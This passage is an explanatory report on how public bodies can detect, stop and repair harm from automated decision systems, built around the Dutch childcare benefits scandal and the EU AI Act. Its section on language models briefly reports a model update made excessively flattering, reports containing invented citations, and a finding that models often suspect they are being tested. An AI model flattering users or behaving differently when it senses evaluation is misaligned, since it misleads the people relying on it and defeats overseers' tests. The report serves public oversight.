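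The process usually began when outsiders discovered a system or its harm. They then gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who eventually decided whether to repair or abandon the system. Most owners who abandoned a system did so by choice. When courts or regulators forced them to, it took much longer, often several years. Press attention could speed up the process. Oregon's child welfare department had used a screening tool for about four years when it decided to drop it, two weeks after an Associated Press story.

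Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, concentrated on how institutions respond to a challenge. They screened 87 candidate cases and kept 43 in which identifiable people had made concrete demands of an identifiable organisation. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. They found six kinds of resistance:

- denying responsibility
- denying or minimising the harm
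- restricting who may complain, and where
- defending the algorithm as the better choice
- keeping information secret
- making small concessions or delaying

Most of these causes also appeared in Robodebt. The department insisted that it had changed nothing, withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman and corrected individual debts while the scheme continued.

Pi and colleagues also compared fast and slow outcomes. Four disputes ended within a year, including one over the algorithm that assigned British school-leavers their A-level grades in 2020. In all four, the harm was immediate and easy to trace to one institution, which had a cheap alternative. For the A-levels, the alternative was to use the grades that teachers had already estimated. A dispute over disability care budgets in Idaho had lasted fourteen years, and the state had still not fully put in place the replacement that a court required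 in 2017.

The Dutch parents had few of the pupils' advantages. The pupils received their grades on the same day and could compare them, while the parents received separate decisions over many years.

The two studies do not independently confirm each other, because Pi and colleagues drew many of their candidates from Johnson's list. Both also depend on public sources, which may not reveal why an organisation gave way and can be wrong about the systems. For example, Pi and colleagues repeat a mistake from the press coverage when they write that the Dutch model treated dual nationality as a risk factor.

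### The systems that nobody hears about

All these comparisons have a selection problem. Inquiries investigate disasters, and researchers need cases with a public record. If an agency notices a fault early and quietly repairs it, there may be no lawsuit, news story or database entry. The known cases may therefore make correction look slower and more dependent on outsiders than it usually is. Harmful systems that nobody has exposed are also missing, and including them would make the overall record look worse.

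The problem also affects the five causes. Suppose nine in ten public agencies divide responsibility for their systems, and that this has no effect on whether they fail. There would still be about a 66 percent chance that four scandals picked at random all showed divided responsibility (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). To learn whether divided responsibility is a cause, researchers would need to know how common it is among agencies that avoided or quickly corrected serious harm. Nobody has collected a sample of such agencies. The inquiries can trace how a particular warning failed, which is better evidence than a count of shared features, but they cannot show how often similar warnings succeed.

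Amsterdam's Smart Check, a model developed by the city to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, is a well-documented case of early correction. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reconstructed the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city left out characteristics such as nationality, tested the model for bias and consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates, who opposed the model.

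The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. Developers reduced this bias by reweighting the training examples, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications for about three months. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The responsible alderman ended the project that November, after the city had spent about €500,000.

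Amsterdam could measure its model's errors and had a baseline to compare them with, and one politician could end the project. Stopping was also easy because the old procedure was still running and the model screened new applicants, so there were no past debts to cancel. After the childcare scandal, the city also knew people would be watching. The Benefits office had none of these advantages by 2019, when admitting a mistake meant reopening thousands of old decisions.

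## How a public body can detect harm from an AI system

Amsterdam could stop its welfare model early because it had tested the model on real applications and compared it with caseworkers. The Benefits department could have run similar checks on its own decisions, mostly with records it already held, using different methods for different kinds of failure.

| Method | Failure it can reveal | What it would have shown at Benefits |
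|---|---|---|
| Random review | Common errors and disproportionate penalties | Debts for a whole year over small amounts, and fraud labels without grounds |
| Control groups | A hit rate that owes little to the model | How many ordinary applications failed the same check |
| Disparity tests | Selection that falls heavily on one group | Single parents and people without Dutch nationality at the top of the list |
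| Outcome tracking | Harm that follows the decision | Repayments that families could not afford |
| Objections and complaints | Wrong decisions that people contest | A high success rate among the few who objected |

### Random review of decisions

The simplest method is for someone to re-examine a random sample of decisions. The sample has to include people the system did not select, or the agency will learn only about those it already suspected.

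The number of random files a public body needs to check depends on how rare the harm is. If a harm affects 1 percent of decisions, the chance that none of *n* random files contains it is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 files. Checking about 300 files therefore gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one case. Dividing three by the rate of harm gives nearly the same answer, so the body would need to check about 3,000 files for a harm that affects one decision in a thousand.

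Common faults show up much sooner. When officials later re-checked the labels of malice or gross negligence, they found that 94 percent were unjustified. At that rate, ten random files would have had a 98 percent chance of containing at least eight unjustified labels.

Officials could have reviewed even the larger sample. The model sent them about 360 childcare applications a month. Reviewing another 25 random files a month would have added 7 percent to that work and provided a sample of 300 in a year.

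The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise the harm. If they miss half the cases, the sample has to double to about 600 files. A larger sample does not help if reviewers judge the files by the rule that causes the harm. An official who applied the all-or-nothing approach would have marked a demand to repay €12,000 over an unpaid €100 as correct every time. The re-check of the labels used newer criteria instead.

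Reviewers therefore need a second standard. They could record the size of each parent's mistake and the amount the agency reclaimed for it. In this example, the amounts are about €92 and €12,000. Even a manager who believed the law required full recovery would have seen the problem in a list of such pairs.

Random review also depends on what is in the file. The Benefits department lost documents that parents had sent, so a reviewer who finds a contract missing cannot tell from the file who lost it. For at least some of the sample, the reviewer has to phone the parent.

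### Control groups

Officials can also use a random sample to test whether a model is worth using. In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the data protection authority, told the tax authority it must be able to show that risk selection finds more violations than random checks alone. It recommended keeping a random sample alongside each algorithm for comparison. The comparison is fair only if officials check both groups the same way, without knowing which group a file belongs to.

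Another control group consists of applications that the model selects but officials deliberately do not review. Suppose Benefits had paid one in ten high-scoring childcare applications (about 36 a month) without a review, then compared those families' final assessments with those of the reviewed families. This would have tested the claim that early corrections spared people larger debts later. If the unreviewed families had ended the year with little or no debt, the reviews would have been causing parents great hardship to solve a minor problem.

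Benefits already let errors through on purpose every month, because the number of reviews depended on how many reviewers were free. Officials may object that this method does the same, but the all-or-nothing approach is a more serious difficulty. If the final assessment also turned small errors into full repayment, the unreviewed families would have ended up with large debts, and the early reviews would have appeared to help the families who received them.

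### Tests for disparities

A disparity test compares how a system treats different groups. The easiest version requires only the list of selected people. In November 2019, Benefits finally examined the applicants with the 1,000 highest childcare scores and found that 87 percent were single, compared with 14 percent of other applicants.

One month's list would have been enough to raise the question of whether selection was related to nationality. If it had been unrelated, about 14 of the 360 childcare applicants would have lacked Dutch nationality. At the average rate that *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* later reported, about 76 did.

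A list of selected applicants can also expose odd indicators. The model scored housing benefit as well, and 42 percent of the applicants it selected had entered a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6 percent of all recipients. The ministry could only guess at the original reasoning, which was probably that a round figure had not come straight from the rental contract. Someone reviewing the list in 2014 could have asked whether a round rent justified delaying a poor household's benefit.

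Overrepresentation does not prove unfair treatment, because one group may make more mistakes. The next step is to compare how often the system wrongly selects people in each group. A simple random sample is often too small for this. Only 4 percent of childcare recipients lacked Dutch nationality, so a sample of 300 files would have included about 12 from this group. To detect a difference between error rates of 10 and 20 percent with reasonable reliability, an agency needs about 200 files from each group. A simple random sample would need about 5,000 files to include 200 from people without Dutch nationality, but if the agency samples each group separately, 400 files are enough.

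Benefits knew its applicants' nationality, but agencies often lack data on ethnicity or disability, which privacy law protects more strictly. *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, September 2026) reported that the data protection authority would let the tax authority use such data in exceptional cases to test for discrimination. This removes an excuse for not testing. The FSV register is a good reason, though, to keep the test data away from the staff who select people for checks.

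Testing only the model for disparities between groups would have missed most of the scandal, because most of the recognised victims came under suspicion in other ways. A public body has to compare the outcomes of the whole automated decision system by group, such as stopped allowances, demands for full repayment and fraud labels.

### Following people after the decision

Benefits' statistics on the model covered nothing after the correction, but much of the damage came later, when parents had to pay. Outcome tracking means choosing a group of people and checking at fixed intervals whether they have, for example, fallen behind on payments, won an appeal or been selected again.

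Some signs of harm take years to appear, but an agency can calculate one useful measure on the day of the decision by dividing the monthly repayment by the family's monthly income. For a debt of €12,000, the result could be about 40 percent. A monthly list of every family above 10 percent would have shown managers the worst cases before a bailiff reached those families.

Tracking individuals over time can also show whether a system repeatedly selects the same people. Only a record of all the checks on a person reveals this, because each check may be defensible by itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the tax authority to find out whether selection in one year leads to selection in later years, or to consequences for other taxes. Its example is chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes, who deduct large care costs and could face extra checks year after year. In a case that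 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in 2023, the software had selected a tax return partly because officials had corrected an earlier one.

The worst consequences are the hardest to track, because they appear in the records of other institutions, such as debt counsellors and youth care services. Even with those records, separating the effect of a decision from the troubles a family already had is difficult, as the mixed research on children in care shows. An agency that waits for proof that its decisions caused the harm will act years too late. Repayments that families could not afford are a cruder measure of harm, but they were visible from the start.

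### Objections and complaints as measurements

Agencies tend to treat complaints as a customer service issue, but complaints are also a sample of possible errors. The sample is biased because people decide for themselves whether to complain. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests combining complaints and objections with reports from third parties and from the staff who use a tool.

The 2024 study of Benefits' files included 100 parents whose childcare allowance officials had stopped. Of these, 21 won a challenge and 70 never made one. If the challenges were decided correctly, between 21 and 91 of the 100 decisions were wrong, depending on how many of the unchallenged ones were. To narrow that range, an agency would have to re-examine some of the unchallenged cases. If it drew 20 of the 70 at random and found 4 wrong decisions, its best estimate would be 14 wrong decisions among the 70,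 and 35 among all 100.

The share of objections that succeed is more informative than the number filed. Sorting objections also helps, since a list by childcare provider would have shown that the CAF 11 disputes had a common origin. Long waiting times are another warning sign, because an agency that leaves objections untouched for years is not learning from them.

This method fails when people cannot complain or are afraid to. Parents who never received a letter, or who were ashamed of being suspected, do not appear in the figures. It also fails if the agency judges objections using the same rule people are objecting to, as Benefits did under the all-or-nothing approach.

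### Whether human review is a safeguard

Many agencies rely on an official to catch the system's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports an early series of three experiments in which Dutch participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants received a prediction of the teachers' performance from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that contradicted it. In the first study, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, found the same, but participants followed either kind of advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype. The third study tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal had become front-page news. They did not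 follow advice more readily when it matched a stereotype, perhaps because the scandal had made them alert to discrimination.

*"Just Like I Thought"* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a similar result from another Dutch experiment, in which police officers followed an algorithm's recommendation when it agreed with their own first judgment. Explaining the recommendation did not increase their trust in it. People who only accept advice they already agree with can reject a bad recommendation, but they will not notice one that matches their own prejudice.

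*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives less reason for confidence. It describes an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some received advice from an AI system that discriminated, others from one designed to be fair. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The participants were not officials, but reviewers at Benefits also worked for an organisation that had to earn back the cost of its checks.

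The amount of work it takes to correct a system also affects how many of its errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions for labelling images. Those who had to correct each error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to report it. The task had little in common with assessing benefits, but the finding probably also applies to offices where officials have to write a justification to disagree with the computer but can agree by pressing a button.

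A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether a risk score improved a judge's bail decisions. The judge received the score for some arrested people, chosen at random, and not for others. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that algorithms alone did worse than the judge. The study covers one court and one tool, but any agency willing to withhold advice in randomly chosen cases can copy its design.

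These experiments show that the quality of human review varies with the task and has to be measured, not that review is useless. How often officials disagree with the system is a poor measure of that quality. At Benefits, reviewers did not lower the payment in about a third of the selected applications, which might have looked like independent judgment even though a strict rule bound them.

Better tests work like those airports use on baggage screeners, which add images of weapons to scans of bags that contain none. An agency can mix in files for which it already knows the right decision and count the errors its reviewers catch. It can also mark files as "high risk" at random. If officials correct the marked files more often than the others, the mark is influencing them. Benefits never ran such a test, so nobody knows how much its reviewers' expectations contributed to the high hit rate.

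What counts as human review is still disputed. In its plan for testing its selection tools, the tax authority asked mainly whether an official could judge that a selection was right. The data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) objected in *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, because it wanted officials to have all the relevant information and be able to change the consequences. This matters because a reviewer at Benefits could have judged a selection correctly and still been unable to soften the penalty.

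### Registers and audits in practice

The Dutch government has a public Algorithm Register, in which agencies describe the algorithms they use, and a framework that lists the requirements for those algorithms. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government published two studies of the register and framework by its own audit service.

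The auditors examined how eight national bodies, including the tax authority, used the framework. Six had barely known of it beforehand, and staff who built or managed algorithms found it too complex. Only three bodies could largely show that their algorithm complied with privacy law. Only two algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose, so most of the bodies could not have told whether their algorithm worked. The framework also dealt mainly with AI and less with other algorithms such as automated risk selection, the type most relevant to the childcare scandal.

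The second study covered 37 register entries from ten national bodies:

- Under "considerations", agencies listed almost nothing but advantages.
- Two-thirds of the entries had an empty field for impact assessments.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.
- Five of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot.

The Algorithm Register's *Calculate childcare allowance* describes the software that calculates the allowance, in use since November 2011. As is typical of the register's entries, it lists advantages (speed, consistency and traceability) but no drawbacks. It explains which data the software uses and when an official steps in, but gives no figures on errors, corrections or successful objections, so a parent cannot learn from it how often the outcome is wrong.

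A register would probably not have exposed the risk classification model either. In 2014 Benefits could truthfully have written in it that the model estimated the risk of an error and that an official always made the decision. That entry would have helped journalists and lawyers ask questions, but to reveal harm it would also have needed to state how many people the model selected, which groups they belonged to and how much they had to repay.

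The tax authority's case shows how slow a serious audit can be. In 2025 it reported to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens on the more than 100 selection tools it was using. The oldest dated from about 1994, and over 15 percent had no known start date. The tax authority had tested very few of the tools for bias. Fewer than 10 percent had a data protection impact assessment, and none had the human rights assessment that the government recommends for algorithms.

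Under pressure from the regulator, the tax authority drew up a plan to test each tool's rules, the tool as a whole and the process around it. It aimed to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risk by 31 December 2026 and to repair faults afterwards. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, welcomed the plan but could not always see why a tool had been given its priority.

The regulator's progress report, *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), reached parliament on 11 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The tax authority had examined only 3 of 100 algorithms, according to Drimble's *Belastingdienst hield tot dusverre slechts 3 van 100 algoritmes tegen het licht* (2026), a notice of an article in Trouw. The report covers the period up to the middle of the year, so the count may be a few months old. The tax authority also needed time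 to develop its testing method, and later tests should go faster. Even so, three is very few for an organisation that has known since 2020 that an unexamined model can cause harm.

*Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (Dagblad010, 2026), a news agency report, says the tax authority failed on 10 of the 12 points the regulator checked. It did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection and could not show that its human review was meaningful. It also lacked adequate logs of who had looked at which data, so it would still have trouble finding out how far a risk score had spread. A spokesperson said it would take several more years to put data protection in order everywhere.

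Since 2022, Benefits' successor, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare allowance. It offers these parents help with reporting changes in time, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. The risk classification model could have been used in a similar way, to prompt a telephone call instead of a stopped payment.

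In May 2025, however, the Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, found serious flaws. Colleagues who looked for abuse could read the notes staff took of their conversations with parents, so a parent who admitted being confused about working hours might give them evidence against her. On 5 December 2026, Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing de Volkskrant, reported that the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the register.

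The report gives no indication that the algorithm has harmed parents on the scale of the old system, and stopping it would deprive some of them of help. But a year and a half after the audit identified a specific risk, the public still could not look up how the algorithm worked. An audit, like an internal memo, can detect a fault that nobody then corrects.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that public bodies are often more open about their algorithms than other organisations, and that smaller organisations lag behind because they lack staff. One body in the audit service's study assigned responsibility for each algorithm separately, which took more work but brought accountability closer to the people who used it. Naming a responsible person also gives reviewers and parents someone to tell when they notice a pattern of harm.

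### What changes with language models and agents

The risk classification model gave officials a number without any reasons for it. A language model can give a fluent explanation for every decision, including the wrong ones, and a reviewer who reads a plausible explanation has less reason to open the case file.

Such errors got through in a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the Australian government on the system that automatically penalises jobseekers. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee because the report cited research that did not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The errors came to light because an academic who knew the field read the report, not through checks by the firm or the department.

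The US Department of Veterans Affairs had a similar problem when it used a language model in 2025 to look for contracts it could cancel. ProPublica found that the tool had valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who compared the output with the contracts could easily have found the mistake.

Reviewers have to check the reasons given for a decision as well as the decision itself. For a random sample of cases, they can compare every factual claim in the explanation with the file. They can also change the fact that supposedly decided a case and run it again. If the stated reason for rejecting an application is a missing contract, but adding the contract doesn't change the result, the explanation was wrong.

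A public body can test an AI system for disparities by changing one personal characteristic in the input and comparing the outputs. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care* (2025), Sam Rickman took the case notes of 617 people receiving social care in England, swapped the gender in each and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described men's needs in more serious terms than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. English councils were already using language models to summarise care notes, but it was not publicly known which models they used. A social worker who reads one summary at a time cannot notice this bias because they have no gender-swapped version to compare it with.

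Updates create a second difficulty. Benefits' own staff made the changes to its model, but an office that rents a language model may find that it behaves differently after the supplier releases a new version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. An official who used the model that week to test a doubtful decision would probably have received praise for it.

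A sample of 300 files is evidence only about the version of the system that handled them. Agencies should record the version with each decision and test every change, before it takes effect, on a fixed set of cases with agreed answers. The fixed set will not contain new kinds of cases, so agencies have to keep reviewing random cases after the change.

It also helps if people keep doing some of the work themselves. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations. Officials also sorted the more than 2,000 responses themselves and got nearly the same results. Once an office relies on the tool, it can make this comparison only if people still sort a random share of the responses by hand.

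The third change is that many offices may share one fault. Suppose 100 municipalities use the same model, each municipality has 30 cases of a certain type a year, and the model mishandles 1 percent of them. A municipality that reviews all 30 of its cases has a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one error, although the model makes about 30 errors a year across all 100 municipalities. If ten municipalities pooled their reviews, they would have 300 cases and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. They can do this only if they know they use the same model, which is difficult to find out because the register has gaps in its coverage of purchased algorithms.

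Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, may also make errors in the steps before a decision. An agent at a benefits office might request documents, wait for a reply and close the file. Someone who reviews only the outcome will see a parent who did not respond. Only a log of the agent's actions would show whether it sent a reminder, and to which address. Officials at Benefits often failed to send reminders, and an agent with the same fault could repeat it in every file. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects new AI applications to need new kinds of controls, which have to be developed alongside them.

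Testing before use will remain necessary, but it may become less informative. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI Systems Are Becoming Harder to Monitor* that models often suspect they are being tested. This makes it more important to check their behaviour in real use.

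## How a public body can stop an AI system and repair the harm

According to government auditors, top officials knew of problems with the group-based approach by February 2014. A legal adviser described the problems in detail in 2017, but nobody at Benefits was required to act on them. Managers could have set aside the findings of better tests too. As well as tests, a public body needs rules about who must respond to a finding, how quickly, and what happens to the people affected in the meantime.

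### Someone who can suspend the process

An agency should name one person who can suspend an automated decision system. That power has to cover the rules and the debt collection as well as the software. If Benefits had switched off the risk classification model in 2014, officials would still have reclaimed whole allowances from parents identified by other means. When Benefits stopped the monthly selections in November 2019, staff kept consulting the last scores for months.

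In April 2014, enforcement managers stopped the allowances of roughly 300 families in CAF 11 before investigators had visited the childminding agency. Someone outside the enforcement team could have held back the letters to the families until the visit, which might have changed the decision.

A suspension can let fraud through. Suppose each of the 300 families received €1,000 a month. A six-week delay would have cost the state €450,000 if all of them were committing fraud, and nothing if all were entitled to the money. Because the risk is serious, a suspension should lapse after a few weeks unless someone gives reasons for renewing it. Pausing the model would have cost much less, because reviewers could have replaced the roughly 360 childcare files it supplied each month with the same number drawn at random.

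The named person may also never use the power, just as the director of Benefits chose to wait in March 2017. The power should therefore belong to someone who doesn't have to meet a target for corrections, and that person should have to record both suspensions and refusals to suspend.

### A written answer by a fixed date

A warning is serious if it alleges that the agency is breaking the law or harming people in more than one case. Whoever receives a serious warning should have to answer in writing within, say, four weeks, stating what the agency will do, what evidence it relied on, and who made the decision.

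If state secretary Eric Wiebes had received a written answer in January 2015, he would have learned that the Ministry of Social Affairs had turned down proportionate recovery. He would then have made the telephone call he had promised, though that might not have led to a milder rule.

Answering internal warnings would probably create less paperwork than managers may fear. The best-documented internal warnings about the childcare allowance number seven over about seven years, so even ten times as many would have required about ten answers a year. A better objection is that agencies miss deadlines, as the compensation scheme for the parents shows. By the end of 2025, courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed the date 14,083 times, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

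Courts normally attach a penalty payment to such an order. In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026) reported that August that two lower courts were still imposing them, because parents would otherwise have no means of forcing a decision. Both positions are understandable. The penalty is paid from public funds, so it doesn't hurt the person responsible for the delay, and it doesn't provide the staff needed to decide thousands of cases.

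Missing the deadline for answering a warning should therefore have an automatic consequence. The warning could go straight to the minister, or the disputed practice could stop until someone answers. This is feasible for ten warnings a year but not for thousands of compensation claims.

### A route past line management

The Palmen memo went no further than the managers it criticised. Officials need a way to send such a memo, unedited, to the minister and an outside body such as the National Ombudsman.

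If the Ombudsman had received Sandra Palmen's advice during his investigation of CAF 11, he could have told the government that its own lawyer also favoured compensation. That might have changed the November 2017 decision to apologise only to parents who turned out to be entitled to the allowance. The 80/20 question could have reached Wiebes the same way in 2015.

Ministers cannot read every memo, but they could read a quarterly list of unresolved warnings, with one line each on the alleged fault and the number of people affected. Officials need to be able to advise ministers in confidence, though that confidentiality should not cover evidence that an agency has broken the law. The outside body should see that evidence itself. In the Robodebt case, the Australian Ombudsman relied on assurances instead.

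### Protection for staff who warn

Dutch law now protects whistleblowers better than it did. A 2016 law banned reprisals but generally expected staff to report internally first. Under the Whistleblower Protection Act, in force since February 2023, employees may go directly to an outside authority. If they report internally, their employer must confirm receipt within seven days and explain within three months how it has assessed the report. An employer that dismisses or demotes someone after they report must prove that the report was not the reason.

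If the present law had applied in March 2017 and Palmen's memo had counted as a report, the managers would have had to answer her by late June. The memo might not have counted, because giving legal advice was her job. An agency can solve this by letting advisers mark a memo as a formal report.

The law protects only people with reasonable grounds to suspect wrongdoing that affects the public interest, and an employer can still show that a dismissal had another cause. These limits make it harder for staff to use the law to avoid fair criticism of their work, a concern employers sometimes raise.

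Of the five measures, protecting people who give warnings would probably have changed the least at Benefits, because several officials there, including Palmen, spoke up anyway. Protection makes it safer to give a warning, but it does little to make managers act promptly on the warnings they receive.

### Pausing the harm during a dispute

In Dutch administrative law, an objection does not normally suspend the decision it challenges. A parent can ask a court for an interim measure, but that takes knowledge and usually a lawyer. Some CAF 11 families therefore went without the allowance while their objections were left unprocessed for years.

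Parents with a pending objection had to wait until November 2019 for debt collection to stop, when state secretary Menno Snel agreed to a general pause under pressure from parliament. They would not have had to wait if collection had stopped automatically for disputed debts.

Dishonest parents could object just to gain time, and some of the money would be gone by the time they lost. But about two in three challenges in the government's 2024 sample succeeded, which suggests that Benefits was often collecting disputed money that it would later have to give back.

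An agency can also limit the loss by collecting only what nobody disputes. The parent in the earlier example, who left €100 of the childcare costs unpaid, would repay €92 at once, and the agency would wait for the outcome of the dispute before collecting the other €11,908. Continuing to pay the monthly allowance is riskier, because the parent would owe that money too if she lost. Benefits could have paid the part a parent had already proved, or asked a judge for a quick decision where it suspected organised fraud.

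### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these measures for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

The risk classification model would probably have counted as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. It learned its weights from examples, so it fits the Act's definition of AI. The ministry could have argued for an exemption because the model only chose files for an official to check. The Act exempts some systems that prepare a decision, but not if they profile people, as this model did. The case is slightly clearer for the model's use on housing benefit applications, because the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance but not childcare.

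Benefits built and used the model, so under the Act it would have had the duties of both a "provider" and a "deployer" (an organisation that uses a system).

| Article | Main duty | What it could have meant at Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | The provider must design the system so that people can understand its output, disregard it and stop the system | Reviewers would have needed more than a file without reasons |
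| 26, deployers' duties | The deployer must give oversight to trained people with real authority, monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the regulator if it may endanger fundamental rights | Someone would have had to pause the model over its use of nationality |
| 27, fundamental rights impact assessment | Before first use, a public body must describe who could suffer harm, how, and what it will do if that happens | Benefits would have had to consider poor single parents and complaints in 2013 |
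| 73, incident reporting | The provider must report a serious incident to the regulator, as a rule within 15 days of learning of it | The discriminatory use of nationality could have qualified |
| 86, explanation | The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affects someone, if the person asks | A parent could have learned that the model had selected her |

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the rules for this class of system to 2 December 2027. Articles 73 and 86 are outside the postponed part of the Act, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they can have little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

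Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless they significantly change the design afterwards. If Benefits were still running its 2013 model in December 2026, it could continue for more than three and a half years before most of the Act's requirements applied. Privacy and equal treatment law would apply throughout, as they did in 2013.

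Even when fully in force, the Act would leave much to the agency's own judgement. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system once it has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights. Benefits' managers had little reason to think so while they looked only at the hit rate. An impact assessment might have made them examine which groups the model selected, but Benefits would have written the assessment itself.

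Articles 73 and 86 also apply only if the system is linked to the harm. Under the Act, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights is a serious incident even if the system caused it only indirectly. Benefits could still have replied that an official had ordered each repayment under a legal rule, and given the same answer to a parent who asked for an explanation. The ministry later made a similar argument in the debate over automated decisions.

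Several of the steps that did the most harm involved no AI and would fall outside the Act altogether:

- the all-or-nothing approach
- the group-based approach in CAF cases
- the malice or gross negligence label
- the FSV register and the supervision list, which staff filled by hand
- the database search for applicants of one nationality
- the check on high allowances, which used a fixed amount

The model selected only about one in eight of the parents the government later compensated. Full compliance with the AI Act would therefore have protected most of the others only if inspecting the model had led someone to question the rest of the process.

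The Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since February 2025, might also have covered Benefits' practice of passing its risk scores to colleagues for other investigations. The ban covers certain scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, but it is uncertain whether a court would call this practice social scoring.

### Hardship and proportionality in Dutch law

Changes in Dutch administrative law have done more to address the repayments. The Council of State ended the all-or-nothing approach in October 2019. In 2020 parliament added a hardship clause to the General Act on Means-Tested Benefits and gave Benefits more room to reduce a repayment in special circumstances. The Council's advisers had recommended a hardship clause sixteen years earlier.

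The courts have since become more willing to test whether a decision is proportionate. In a February 2022 case about the closure of a house where police had found drugs, the Council of State ruled that judges may ask whether a measure is suitable, necessary, and reasonable in its effects on the person. Until then, judges had usually intervened only if the authority could not reasonably have reached its decision.

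This test may not protect parents in a future scandal, because Dutch courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for conflicting with the constitution or with general principles of law. In March 2023 the Council of State held that judges can depart from a mandatory rule in such an Act only because of special circumstances that parliament did not take into account. If parliament knowingly passes a harsh rule, as it might have done in the mood of 2013, a parent may still lose. The parent might still win by relying on an international treaty, because Dutch courts can set aside a statute that conflicts with certain treaty rights.

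The cabinet's fear in 2004 that exceptions would overwhelm the system had some basis, because the number of payments is so large. The Ministerie van Financiën expected to pay 8.3 million allowances in 2026, worth about €22 billion. But most of these payments need no exception. A clause allowing exceptions can be workable if officials have to consider it only before a drastic step, such as reclaiming more than a tenth of a family's income. They would have to do so without waiting for the family to ask, because parents can't invoke a clause they don't know exists.

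### What late correction costs

In 2020 the government decided to compensate victims well beyond CAF 11, and the scheme shows how hard it is to repair this kind of harm years later. Parents who passed a quick initial test received €30,000, whatever they had lost. A full assessment followed, in which the compensation office reviewed the parent's history and sometimes awarded more. Parents could then claim for additional damage, such as a lost house or lost income. The government also took over or cancelled many debts. State secretary Palmen's progress report (2026) covers separate schemes for children, former partners and surviving relatives.

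By the end of 2025 the office had completed almost all the full assessments, for nearly 70,000 parents, and recognised 43,753 people as victims. About 60 percent of them received exactly €30,000, and the average payment was about €40,400. According to the Tweede Kamer document, the whole operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, out of the €11.6 billion the government had made available.

That is about €158,000 for each recognised victim, although only €1.7 billion, a quarter of the total, had gone on the basic compensation. The rest included debts, additional damage, support for families and the organisation itself. The repair had cost 276 times the €25 million that Benefits was given each year under the 2013 plan to check benefits more strictly.

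More than 20,000 parents had claimed for additional damage by 1 June 2026, and the Ministerie van Financiën expected about 26,000 to do so in total. It told parliament that the original committee for these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years, so it was moving parents to two other routes. One is MijnHerstel, the ministry's digital portal. After half a year it had dealt with just over 500 parents, of whom about 75 had signed a settlement. The other is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien, which listens to a parent's story and uses it to work out the compensation. SGH still had about 7,250 claims.

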